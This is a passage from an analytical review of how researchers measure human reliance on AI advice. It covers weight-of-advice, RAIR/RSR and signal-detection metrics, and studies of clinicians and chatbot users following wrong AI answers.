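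*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a person's final estimate can be close to the aid's either because they moved towards it or because they started near it. If the aid advises 60, someone who moves from 40 to 59 has a weight of advice of 0.95, while someone who starts at 59 and stays there has a weight of 0.

The formula works badly when the initial estimate is close to the advice, a problem that *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) also notes. Moving from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 gives a weight of 3, even though the estimate changed little. If the initial estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Researchers often change weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted.

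The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice was good. If 60% of the cells were tumour cells, the pathologist's move from 40% to 55% was an improvement, but if the true figure was 40%, the advice made a correct estimate wrong. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and suggest that moving halfway is generally rational when the advice is independent and well meant. That makes sense if the adviser is about as accurate as the person, but a much more accurate adviser deserves more weight.

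### RAIR and RSR

In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of reliance for questions with right and wrong answers. Both use only the cases in which the person was right and the aid was wrong, or the reverse.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person adopted the aid's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the aid right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the aid wrong

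A perfect user would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always accepts the aid's advice scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, made the same calculation for 10 datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. People adopted right advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases, and kept their own right answer against wrong advice in 80%. Out of every 100 decisions, the AI correctly contradicted the person in 21 and wrongly in 13, so people missed about 14 chances to correct themselves and gave up fewer than three right answers. Neither rate gives this balance by itself, because the balance also depends on how often the AI contradicts people correctly and how often it does so wrongly.

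### Telling right from wrong, or accepting more of everything

A person's RAIR can rise because they have become better at recognising right advice, or because they have become more willing to accept any advice. Signal detection theory separates the two using the hit rate, which is the share of right advice the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of wrong advice they accept.

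d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The measure d′ ("d prime") shows how well the person tells right advice from wrong, and 0 means not at all. The criterion, c, measures readiness to accept advice, and is negative for someone inclined to accept it.

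Suppose someone accepts 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5. After a warning about the aid's mistakes, the same person accepts 50% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice. Overreliance has fallen, but d′ is still 1 and c has risen to +0.5, which means the person has become more suspicious of the advice but no better at spotting errors.

The formulas fail for anyone who accepts everything or nothing, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count, as *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) does.

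Measured reliance sometimes improves only because people become readier to accept advice. If an aid is usually right, accepting more of all its advice is enough to raise the share that people handle correctly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised that share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

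Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, combine the two rates differently, dividing the share of right advice that people adopt by the share of wrong advice they adopt. A result of 1 means that people cannot tell right advice from wrong. But the ratio can be high even for people who hardly use the aid. Someone who adopts 10% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice scores 10 while missing nine out of ten chances to improve.

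The best criterion depends on the payoffs and on how often the aid is right, so it may not be zero (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). On the rational-reliance view, people should therefore become readier to accept advice when the aid improves and less ready when errors become more serious, even if their d′ stays the same.

### Errors of omission

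These measures do not work for errors of omission, because a person who misses a problem that the aid did not flag might also have missed it without the aid. Researchers cannot solve this by asking for an initial answer, because asking people whether anything is wrong prompts them to look for problems.

Studies of overreliance need a comparison group that does the same work without the aid, as some students did in Skitka's experiment. If readers with detection software miss 30 of 100 tumours that it left unmarked, and readers without it miss 22 of the same 100, the software accounts for about eight of the 30 misses and the rest are ordinary human error. Both groups have to see the same images, because tumours that software misses are probably harder than average for people too. Even then, the comparison doesn't show which eight tumours a reader would have found without the software.

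### 46 physicians and 736 decisions

The same results can look reassuring or alarming, depending on the measure. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

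Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| Physician's initial answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **736** | **608** |

RAIR was 110 of 171, or 64.3%, and RSR was 31 of 48, or 64.6%. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases, so a physician whom CORA wrongly contradicts has a 35% risk of doing so. But using CORA left a physician with a worse answer in only 23 cases, about 3% of all decisions.

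Physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times, but RSR includes only the 17 decisions in which CORA was wrong. In the other six, CORA had also been right, so the changes were not overreliance. Perhaps something in the cited passages raised a doubt.

Figures from different studies are easy to compare wrongly. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues report for pathology experts is a share of all decisions, so it is comparable to the 3%, not the 35%.

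The physicians lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They rejected CORA's right answer 61 times when their own was wrong, and accepted its wrong answer 17 times when their own was right. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher by accepting all its advice. Perfect judgement about when to accept it would have given 692 right answers (94%).

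No group of physicians reconsidered their answers without CORA, so a second look might explain some of the improvement. It probably explains little, because physicians made all 110 corrections in cases where CORA was right and none in the 44 cases where both the physician and CORA were wrong. However, a wrong suggestion may have steered some physicians away from the right answer.

### Citations that seemed to support the answer

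The overall rates do not show the large difference between answers with and without a citation that the physician judged supportive. The values of d′ and c below can be calculated from the published counts if giving up a right answer is treated as accepting CORA's wrong one.

| | RAIR | RSR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At least one citation seemed supportive** | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 0.34 | −0.56 |
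| **No citation seemed supportive** | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| **All** | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 0.74 | 0.00 |

Physicians were much more willing to accept CORA's answer, right or wrong, when a citation seemed to support it, and this shift is far too large to be chance. They may also have been worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but there were so few wrong answers that the difference in d′ could easily be chance.

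Chanda and colleagues suggest that a cited passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look proven even when the passage does not prove it. That is plausible, but they did not vary the citations. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already persuaded by it may have read the passages more generously.

It was also reasonable to give weight to the citations. In these disagreements, CORA was right in 84% of cases when a citation seemed supportive and in 67% when none did. If the physicians had always followed CORA, they would have got 121 answers right instead of 101 in the supported cases, and 50 instead of 40 in the unsupported cases. This favours the rational-reliance view's claim that deferring is reasonable, but not its claim that people are good judges of when to defer. The comparison also assumes that every mistake is equally serious,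 which is true in an exam but not in a clinic.

### What people do before they accept an answer

A wrong final answer does not show whether the person ever doubted it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, trying to check it, succeeding in doing so, and relying on it. All 18 studies they list examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two scepticism.

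The step a person reached helps tell the views apart. Someone who never tried to check may have taken a shortcut or made a reasonable bet. Someone who opened the right source and missed the error fits the attention view, or the design view if the source was hard to use. Someone who found the error and accepted the answer anyway probably saw the machine as an authority.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of these steps in records of clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. They planted errors in a chatbot's answers and had 77 people use it to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They then compared these records with how far the errors affected people's final work.

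In the trip-planning task, the most overreliant participants typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. The least overreliant did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. None of the patterns linked to high overreliance included careful reading at the start of the summary and planning tasks. In the equipment task, some overreliant participants hesitated and questioned the chatbot but then accepted its answer.

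These signs are suggestive, but some come from very few participants. One pattern, in which participants went back to the chatbot for each item they ranked, came from seven participants. Liu and colleagues also told participants to use the chatbot and take the task seriously or risk losing some of their pay. They set time limits that made the chatbot necessary, so some of the copying may be due to time pressure. Copying is also sensible when the text is right, so researchers can't tell from copying alone whether participants were taking a shortcut or reasonably relying on the chatbot. They also need to know how reliable the chatbot was and how serious an error would be.

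### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and each new model or interface may need another one, so researchers have asked whether language models could simulate users. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this against an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded to sound more or less certain, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

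The simulated users did not reproduce the human results. Even the closest model's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. When the AI sounded certain about college mathematics, people relied on it 90.1% of the time, but this model did so only 43.2% of the time. One small model always chose to look the answer up.

A simulation could still help researchers decide what to test on people if it got the differences between conditions right. But the closest model's estimates of how reliance varied between subjects such as mathematics and law were off by an average of 8.3 points, whereas assuming no variation would have been off by only 4.6. Stronger models may do better, since Wang and Hu tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters. They also had only one human experiment to compare the models with.

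## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

In several experiments, wrong advice misled clinicians in roughly a third of the cases they would otherwise have got right. On the rational-reliance view, they should be harder to mislead than this, because they are doing familiar work, have years of training to judge an answer by, and could kill someone by making a mistake. Published figures range from about 5% to over 60%, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

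### Prescribing software and electrocardiograms

Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, asked 26 British general practitioners to prescribe for 20 imaginary patients, first alone and then after seeing a computer's advice, which was wrong 30% of the time. The doctors switched from a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of the 520 cases and from a wrong one to a right one in 13.1%, so their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%.

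The 5.2% understates how readily doctors gave up right answers for wrong advice, because in most cases they were already wrong or the advice was right. Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random, so doctors who were initially right should have received wrong advice in about 0.504 × 0.3 × 520 = 79 cases. They gave up their answer in 27 of these, or about 34%. By the same reasoning, they were initially wrong and received right advice in about 181 cases, and they corrected themselves in 68, or 38%. They were therefore almost as likely to accept bad advice as good advice, and their accuracy improved overall because good advice was more common.

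Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested prescribing alerts, which can cause errors of both omission and commission. They gave 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree nine patient scenarios, each with a list of drugs to prescribe. Every list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software flagged that drug, in others no software checked the list, and in the rest the software missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

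| | Missed the dangerous drug | Left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| **No alerts** | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| **Right alerts** | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| **Wrong alerts** | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students missed about half the dangerous drugs without the software, so the wrong alerts account for only about 29 percentage points of the 77.8%. Some of those 29 points may be due to the experiment's design, because the software always made both mistakes together, and a student who had just dealt with one alert may have assumed that the software had found the problem.

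These alerts do more good than harm when they are right in more than about 67% of scenarios, assuming that both kinds of mistake count equally and that students behave the same way however reliable the software is. That is close to the 70% threshold that Wickens and Dixon estimated from very different tasks. But the mistakes are not equally serious. One of the nine dangerous prescriptions was potentially lethal, while leaving out a safe drug may do little harm if it lasts a day and great harm if it lasts a year.

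Both experiments used imaginary patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or thin the blood. Some clinicians might have misread the trace without the computer, so it misled them in at most a quarter of cases.

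### Early aids for reading mammograms

The software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms was meant only to draw attention to places a reader might have overlooked. Readers who had already decided to recall a woman for more tests were not supposed to change their minds if the software marked nothing.

Early studies concluded that on average the software either helped or made no difference. The harm that Alberdi and colleagues found to some readers' decisions didn't show in that average because the software also reduced other readers' errors. American clinics adopted such software widely. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the benefit that everyone had assumed.

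### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them a grade that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggested grades were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall on the 40 (calculated) |
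|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

These figures show that expertise doesn't make people immune to wrong suggestions, but they don't measure how much those suggestions lowered accuracy. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have graded them without one. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got, say, 60% right on their own, the correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40.

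Someone who accepted every suggestion would have got 28 of the 40 right, or 70%. That is better than the two less experienced groups did and about as good as the most experienced group (last column). The less experienced radiologists therefore lost more by rejecting correct suggestions than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

The ten correct suggestions at the start were also misleading. Someone who knew nothing about the aid's reliability and then saw it get ten cases right could reasonably estimate that it was right about 92% of the time. It was right in 70% of the next 40 cases. Some of the radiologists' errors may therefore have been sensible responses to a record that the experimenters had arranged. This explanation is weaker for the aid's most obvious errors, which the radiologists could have seen in the image.

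The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. In a clinic, these errors would lead to unnecessary tests and worry more often than to missed cancers.

### Why the pathologists seem to do better

In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts replaced a sound estimate with an AI's wrong one in 7% of cases. This result does not show that pathologists resist bad advice ten times as well as radiologists.

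Most of the gap arises because the 7% is a share of all the pathologists' estimates, while the radiologists' figures cover only the wrong suggestions. If we again assume that the radiologists would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions turned about 12% of all 40 grades from correct to incorrect for the inexperienced radiologists and about 4% for the most experienced. The pathologists' 7% falls between these figures.

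The two experiments also set different standards for a right answer. The radiologists had to choose the exact grade, but Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. An expert who raised an estimate from 50% to 80% because of the AI would still be counted as right if the true figure was 60%. In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier figure 0.55. The experts therefore moved almost halfway towards the AI's figure, but their estimates seldom crossed 25% as a result.

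The pathologists could also check the AI more easily because the screen showed which cells it had detected. It was a working system that made real errors, not ones inserted for the study. About half its outputs contained substantial errors, so the pathologists had many chances to learn to doubt it.

The experts made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same figure, and no control group made the second estimate without the AI. Some of the 38 estimates that got worse, and some of the 29 that improved, may have changed because of ordinary variation.

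### The same mammograms with and without AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers with and without an aid, which avoids the main weakness of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, examined them again with a commercial AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers when working alone and 39% with the AI.

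This is strong evidence that an aid can mislead experienced readers by failing to mark a cancer, but some of the fall may have another cause. The set also included 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked. If the readers had simply deferred to the AI, they should have recalled more of these women, but they recalled fewer, and the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Perhaps readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, and would have missed more cancers even without the AI. A group that read the mammograms twice without the AI would have shown whether this happened.

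The scores beside the AI's marks may also explain it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. A mark with a low score is arguably advice that the area is probably harmless, which was correct in this case.

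Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. Pesapane takes this as the reason they missed more cancers with the AI: the AI reassured readers, so they searched less. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why they missed so many more. It is at least as likely that they looked at the right place but judged it less suspicious because the AI had not marked it, which is the stricter standard Alberdi and colleagues described.

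Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested whether forming an opinion first protects radiologists from wrong AI advice in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade before deciding, they followed the wrong grade in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after their own reading, they changed to the wrong grade in 61 of 180 (33.9%). If radiologists followed wrong advice because they used the AI's grade as a shortcut in place of their own reading, the difference should have been much larger.

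Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI seemed to halve both rates, to about 17%. However, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists read the mammograms in three phases, with the heatmaps in the last. By then they had seen the same images twice and had more experience of the AI's mistakes, so the heatmaps may explain only part of the drop.

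Radiologists sometimes defer less to a machine than to a colleague. In many European screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists in Strasbourg review first readings made by an AI or by another radiologist. The odds that they would overturn a wrong reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Telling them that the first reader was an AI raised the share of readings they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

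The radiologists' extra suspicion of the AI counts against the idea that clinicians treat a computer as an authority, although some of the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The radiologists rejected 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on harmless lumps. They also let many errors stand, whether the first reader was AI or human. According to the published counts, they found 20 of the 52 cancers that a first reader had missed and cleared 193 of the 394 breasts that a first reader had wrongly flagged. The final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it flagged too many healthy breasts.

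### Doctors using language models

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

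Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who received the altered set scored 73.3%. The second score is an average over three altered cases and three unaltered ones. If the second group did as well as the first on the unaltered cases, it scored about 62% on the altered ones, a difference of 23 points.

All the doctors had the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. There was also no group without the model, so the 23-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) makes a similar comparison for trainee radiologists. They chose the right next step for a patient in 84.0% of cases when a language model's estimate of the cancer risk was sound, and in 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong.

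*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates the influence of bad advice from ordinary error. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140 consultations, chosen at random.

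When doctors could see the assistant's main suggestion and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When they could not see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Most of the matches that look like deference would therefore have happened anyway. Doctor and assistant could make the same mistake separately because the assistant received only the answers to the doctor's own questions, so if the doctor didn't ask about a vital symptom, both lacked that information.

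The remaining difference was about 17 percentage points, which means that seeing the wrong suggestion misled doctors in about 28% of the cases where they would otherwise have avoided that mistake. With so few consultations, the true effect could be anywhere from zero to more than twice as large.

Right suggestions seem to have swayed doctors almost as much as wrong ones. Assuming the assistant was right in all the other consultations, doctors' first diagnoses matched its suggestion 82% of the time when they could see it and 64% when they could not, a difference of about 18 points. The doctors still benefited, because the assistant was right more often than not. The share of consultations in which one of their three diagnoses was correct rose from 65% to 75%.

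The gain came from the hardest cases, and on the easiest quarter the doctors did about eight points worse with the assistant. This fits the idea that people who already know the answer have little to gain from advice and could be misled by it. But Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how well the unassisted doctors had done on them. A case those doctors got wrong through bad luck would count as hard, and the assistant would then seem to help with it. The paper's listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

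Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Doctors in that trial lost far more by not using the model's right answers than by following any of its errors.

All of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current models, so the results are a better guide to how doctors respond to a wrong answer than to how often they will receive one.

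### Evidence from hospitals and screening programmes

The best evidence from practice concerns overall results. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, nearly 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by the standard two readers or with AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 under standard reading, and their workload was 44% lower.

Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light in the group screened with the AI and 1.76 in the group screened without it, a difference that could be chance. If readers were missing many cancers because the AI had not marked them, the rate should have been higher with the AI. Readers correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

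This result suggests that errors like those in the British experiment are uncommon in a well-run programme. It doesn't mean that readers caught the AI's mistakes, because an AI that helped them find ten extra cancers and caused them to miss two would still look good in such a trial. But the trial does show that taking this AI away because readers sometimes follow its errors would probably have left more cancers undetected.

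Far fewer field studies look for the AI's influence in doctors' own records. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then gave the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with the chatbot and 4.4 minutes without it.

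Tao and colleagues worried that rushed doctors would copy the chatbot's conclusions, so they tested whether a computer could distinguish notes by doctors who had received a report from notes by those who had not. The computer did only slightly better than chance, which they call compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's text directly.

It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor who believed a wrong diagnosis and wrote it down in the usual style would leave a note like any other. The doctors also had little advice to resist. In each part of the notes that Tao and colleagues compared, the chatbot's report contradicted the specialist's note in fewer than 6% of cases, although many notes were blank. The researchers did not establish which of the chatbot's diagnoses were wrong, so the trial cannot show how the specialists responded to the wrong ones.

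### What would settle the size of the effect

To measure the effect of wrong advice in routine care, researchers would need to know what the aid advised, whether it was right, and what similar clinicians would have decided without it. Hospitals could get all three by copying the design from Madrid. They would run the aid on every case but hide its output in a random sample, record the clinicians' decisions, and establish the right answer later from biopsies or follow-up. The effect of wrong advice is the difference in error rates between cases where clinicians saw it and cases where it was hidden. The same data would show how much correct advice helped.

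Hiding a useful aid may harm some patients. Having clinicians record a decision before they see the aid's output would protect patients better, but the clinicians might then read more carefully than usual.

The larger obstacle is that good aids seldom make serious mistakes. In the Swedish trial, about eight women in every 1,000 had a cancer that readers found at screening or that appeared before the next screening. Suppose an AI misses one in ten of these cancers. If its failure to flag them cut the share that readers caught from 70% to 40%, roughly as happened in Britain, researchers would need about 80 cancers that the AI missed to have a good chance of detecting the fall. That would mean screening about 100,000 women. For a fall from 70% to 60%, they would need about 700 missed cancers and nearly 900,000 women.

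Electrocardiograms would be easier to start with because hospitals record them in enormous numbers and a panel of cardiologists could establish the right reading within days, without waiting years for a cancer to appear.

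## How often do people follow wrong answers from language models?

When a chatbot gives people a wrong answer to a reasoning puzzle they asked it about, they follow that answer about three times in four. This rate is higher than most of the figures for clinicians, but the comparison is difficult because many of the clinicians recorded their own answer before they saw the advice.

People also have less to check a language model's answer against than pilots have in a cockpit. Language models answer almost any question fluently and with reasons, and their wrong answers read much like their right ones. They have no alarm that might fail to sound, so most of the errors people make with them are errors of commission.

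### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person tried seven puzzles of a type in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o about each puzzle as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer the other half, each with a short explanation.

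The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 had no chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. These rates give

d′ = z(92.7%) − z(79.8%) = 1.45 − 0.83 = 0.62

Someone with a d′ of 0.62 who saw a right and a wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. People could therefore distinguish right answers from wrong ones a little, but they were so ready to accept answers (c = −1.14) that they accepted most of the wrong ones too.

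Many people who followed the chatbot's wrong answers would have been wrong anyway. People without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give. A fairer measure is the share of right answers people lost. Those who had the chatbot, whether or not they consulted it, got 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong. That is 14.3 points lower, so they lost 31% of the right answers they would otherwise have given, close to the third that several experiments found among clinicians.

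The loss was larger among people who asked the chatbot. When it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time, so they can have been right at most 20.2% of the time. If they would have scored 45.8% alone, they lost more than half their right answers. This estimate of the loss may be too high, since people who are worse at puzzles probably ask more often.

Yet people did slightly better with this chatbot than without it. They got 71.0% of the puzzles right when it was set to be right, for an average of about 51% across both kinds of puzzle. The chatbot was wrong half the time, but people were wrong more often than that on their own. If they behaved the same way whatever its reliability, it would have helped them as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. That is far below the 70% threshold that Wickens and Dixon estimated for older aids, because these people did so badly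 on their own.

The chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. That increase was about twice the increase in their scores.

### Time limits, bonuses and feedback

The other two experiments changed the conditions. The values of d′ here follow from the published rates.

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ |
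|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| **Second, no time limit** | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| **Second, 30 seconds a puzzle** | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| **Third, no bonus or feedback** | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| **Third, bonus and feedback** | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

In the second experiment, which had 485 participants, people with a 30-second limit did not rely on the chatbot more than people without one. They consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without a limit, and the two groups followed its wrong answers about equally often. The time limit lowered scores by a similar amount whether or not the chatbot was right. These results do not fit the shortcut view, which implies that people short of time should rely on the chatbot more, but the test is not a clean one because typing a question and reading the reply also take time. The negative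 d′ could easily be due to chance.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each puzzle they got right, and found out immediately after each one whether their answer was correct. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. The group also followed slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

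This is weaker evidence than it looks that people can protect themselves when they have a reason to, though it agrees with experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which a bonus reduced overreliance. The bonus and feedback here also made people much better at the puzzles. On the one puzzle that each person did without the chatbot, those with the bonus and feedback got 64.2% right and the others 42.4%. When the chatbot was wrong, the two groups got 45.5% and 30.7% right, relative drops of 29% and 28% from their unaided scores. By this measure, the bonus and feedback improved people's reasoning without reducing the harm done by a wrong answer. The comparison is rough, because it rests on a single unaided puzzle per person.

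Shaw and Nave also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Someone who learns the result after every puzzle soon finds out that the chatbot is often wrong. Few people who ask a chatbot about a tax rule or a rash learn that quickly whether the answer was wrong, if they learn it at all.

### What "cognitive surrender" adds

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person deliberately hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator and keeps thinking about the rest. They also consider it broader than automation bias, which they associate with specific errors. Someone who has surrendered has stopped deliberating altogether and may come to regard the AI's reasoning as their own.

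The experiments do not establish that people followed the chatbot without deliberating, because they did not record what people thought before answering. Across all three, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7% they rejected its answer and got the puzzle right, which Shaw and Nave counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1% they rejected its answer and still got the puzzle wrong. The surrender count includes someone who works on the bat-and-ball puzzle, wrongly arrives at 10 cents and then sees that the chatbot agrees, even though that person did deliberate. It leaves out anyone who copies a right answer without reading the puzzle.

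The rise in confidence is better evidence that people don't follow the chatbot only to save effort. In the third experiment, people felt about as sure of their answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Someone who knowingly took a shortcut might feel some doubt. But people would also feel equally sure if they had thought about both answers and could not tell which was wrong.

Under their theory, surrender can be sensible when the machine is better than the person. "Surrender" is so a useful name for a common pattern, but the term doesn't establish which of the four views explains it. To show that people had stopped deliberating, researchers would need to record something else, such as how long people spent on a puzzle after reading the reply, or whether they could later explain their answer.

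### The collapse of "I don't know"

Most experiments on reliance don't let people answer "I don't know". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how AI advice affects their use of this option. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

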